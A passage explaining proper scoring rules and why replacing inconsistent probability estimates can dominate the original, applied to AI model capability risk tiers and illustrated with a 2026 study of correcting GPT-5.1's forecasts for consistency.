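Both replacements score better than the original in every row, so the assessors have no reason to keep the original as their final estimate. Likewise, changing the inconsistent probabilities about HIV from 99.9% and 1% to 99.45% and 0.55% gives a slightly better score whether or not HIV causes AIDS.

The proof requires a finite list of claims and a total penalty that is the sum of the penalties for each claim. The scoring rule must also be continuous and "proper", which means that people get their best expected score only by reporting what they believe. Squared error is proper, but absolute error isn't, because someone who thinks a claim is 60% likely can lower their expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.47 by reporting 65%. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results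 for Proper Scoring Rules*, describes an extension to penalties that aren't simple sums and proves that a condition weaker than continuity is enough. The result doesn't apply to bare labels such as "High", so assessors can use it only if they give probabilities.

The theorem doesn't determine which consistent set they should choose. Neither replacement in the table beats the other in every row, and Predd and colleagues proved that the same is true of any two consistent sets. So no other consistent set beats the disastrous belief about HIV in every possible outcome, because that belief is also consistent.

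The choice also depends on how much each mistake matters. If errors about High and Critical count equally, the nearest consistent estimate is 45% for both tiers. If errors about Critical count four times as much, it's 48% for both. The true chances may not be among the guaranteed improvements. For example, if they are 5% for Critical and 10% for High, reporting them would score far better than the original estimates when the model is below High and far worse when it's Critical.

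Assessors have to choose by looking at the evidence behind each number. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps. It took GPT-5.1's forecasts on groups of related questions and corrected them in several ways.

| Correction | Change in Brier score (lower is better) | Violations of nesting removed |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the nearest consistent set | −2.8% | 100% |
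| Ask GPT-5.1 to make the forecasts consistent | +4.0% | 100% |
| Train a model that reads the reasoning behind every forecast | −9.3% | 83% |
| The same, without the reasoning | −2.7% | 79% |
| The same, with the reasoning but no reward for consistency | −9.7% | 37% |

Nearly all the extra accuracy came from reading the reasoning. Rewarding consistency removed many more violations but made no significant difference to accuracy. In Rowan 1's biology tests, the transcripts of the refused questions and the results from a version that rarely refuses are the equivalent of that reasoning. Replacing "High" and "Below High" with a compromise tier would remove the contradiction without anyone checking those transcripts or results.
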